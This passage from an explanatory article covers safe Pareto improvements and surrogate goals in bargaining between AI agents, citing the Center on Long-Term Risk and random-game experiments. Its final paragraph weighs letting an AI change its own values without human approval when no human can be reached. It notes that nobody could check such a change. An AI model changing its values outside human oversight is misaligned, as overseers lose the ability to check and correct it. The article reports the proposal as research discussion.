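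The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit their own programs at the same time. If one player submits first, its willingness to renegotiate could reveal something about its position. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choices, but the center has not yet checked this carefully.

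The group is less sure about the assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation. An agent might apply a crude test, such as whether a counterpart renegotiates at all, and demand more from those that do. The group also found that one of the published programs offers its fallback without enough conditions, so a counterpart can bargain harder at little risk. The group thinks this is easy to fix.

Agents must also be able to trust that the improvement hasn't raised the other side's demands (the third row of the table above). The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart accepts the improvement. Accepting doesn't leave the counterpart worse off. But the AI might have demanded only 50 percent if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse the improvement. In that case, the prospect of a milder conflict has raised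 the AI's demand, which makes real conflict more likely with agents that don't accept the improvement. Researchers haven't settled whether agents should insist on ruling this out.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements possible much more often, but it tended to make choosing among those improvements harder, because payments could also shift the gains from one player to the other.

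Research on these problems is still early. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the risks from interacting AI systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied". The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain they will. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material. They plan to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

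Their main practical concern is that people or early AIs will accidentally rule out these improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. Such an exception would need very careful wording, since it would let an AI change its own values when nobody could check what it was doing.
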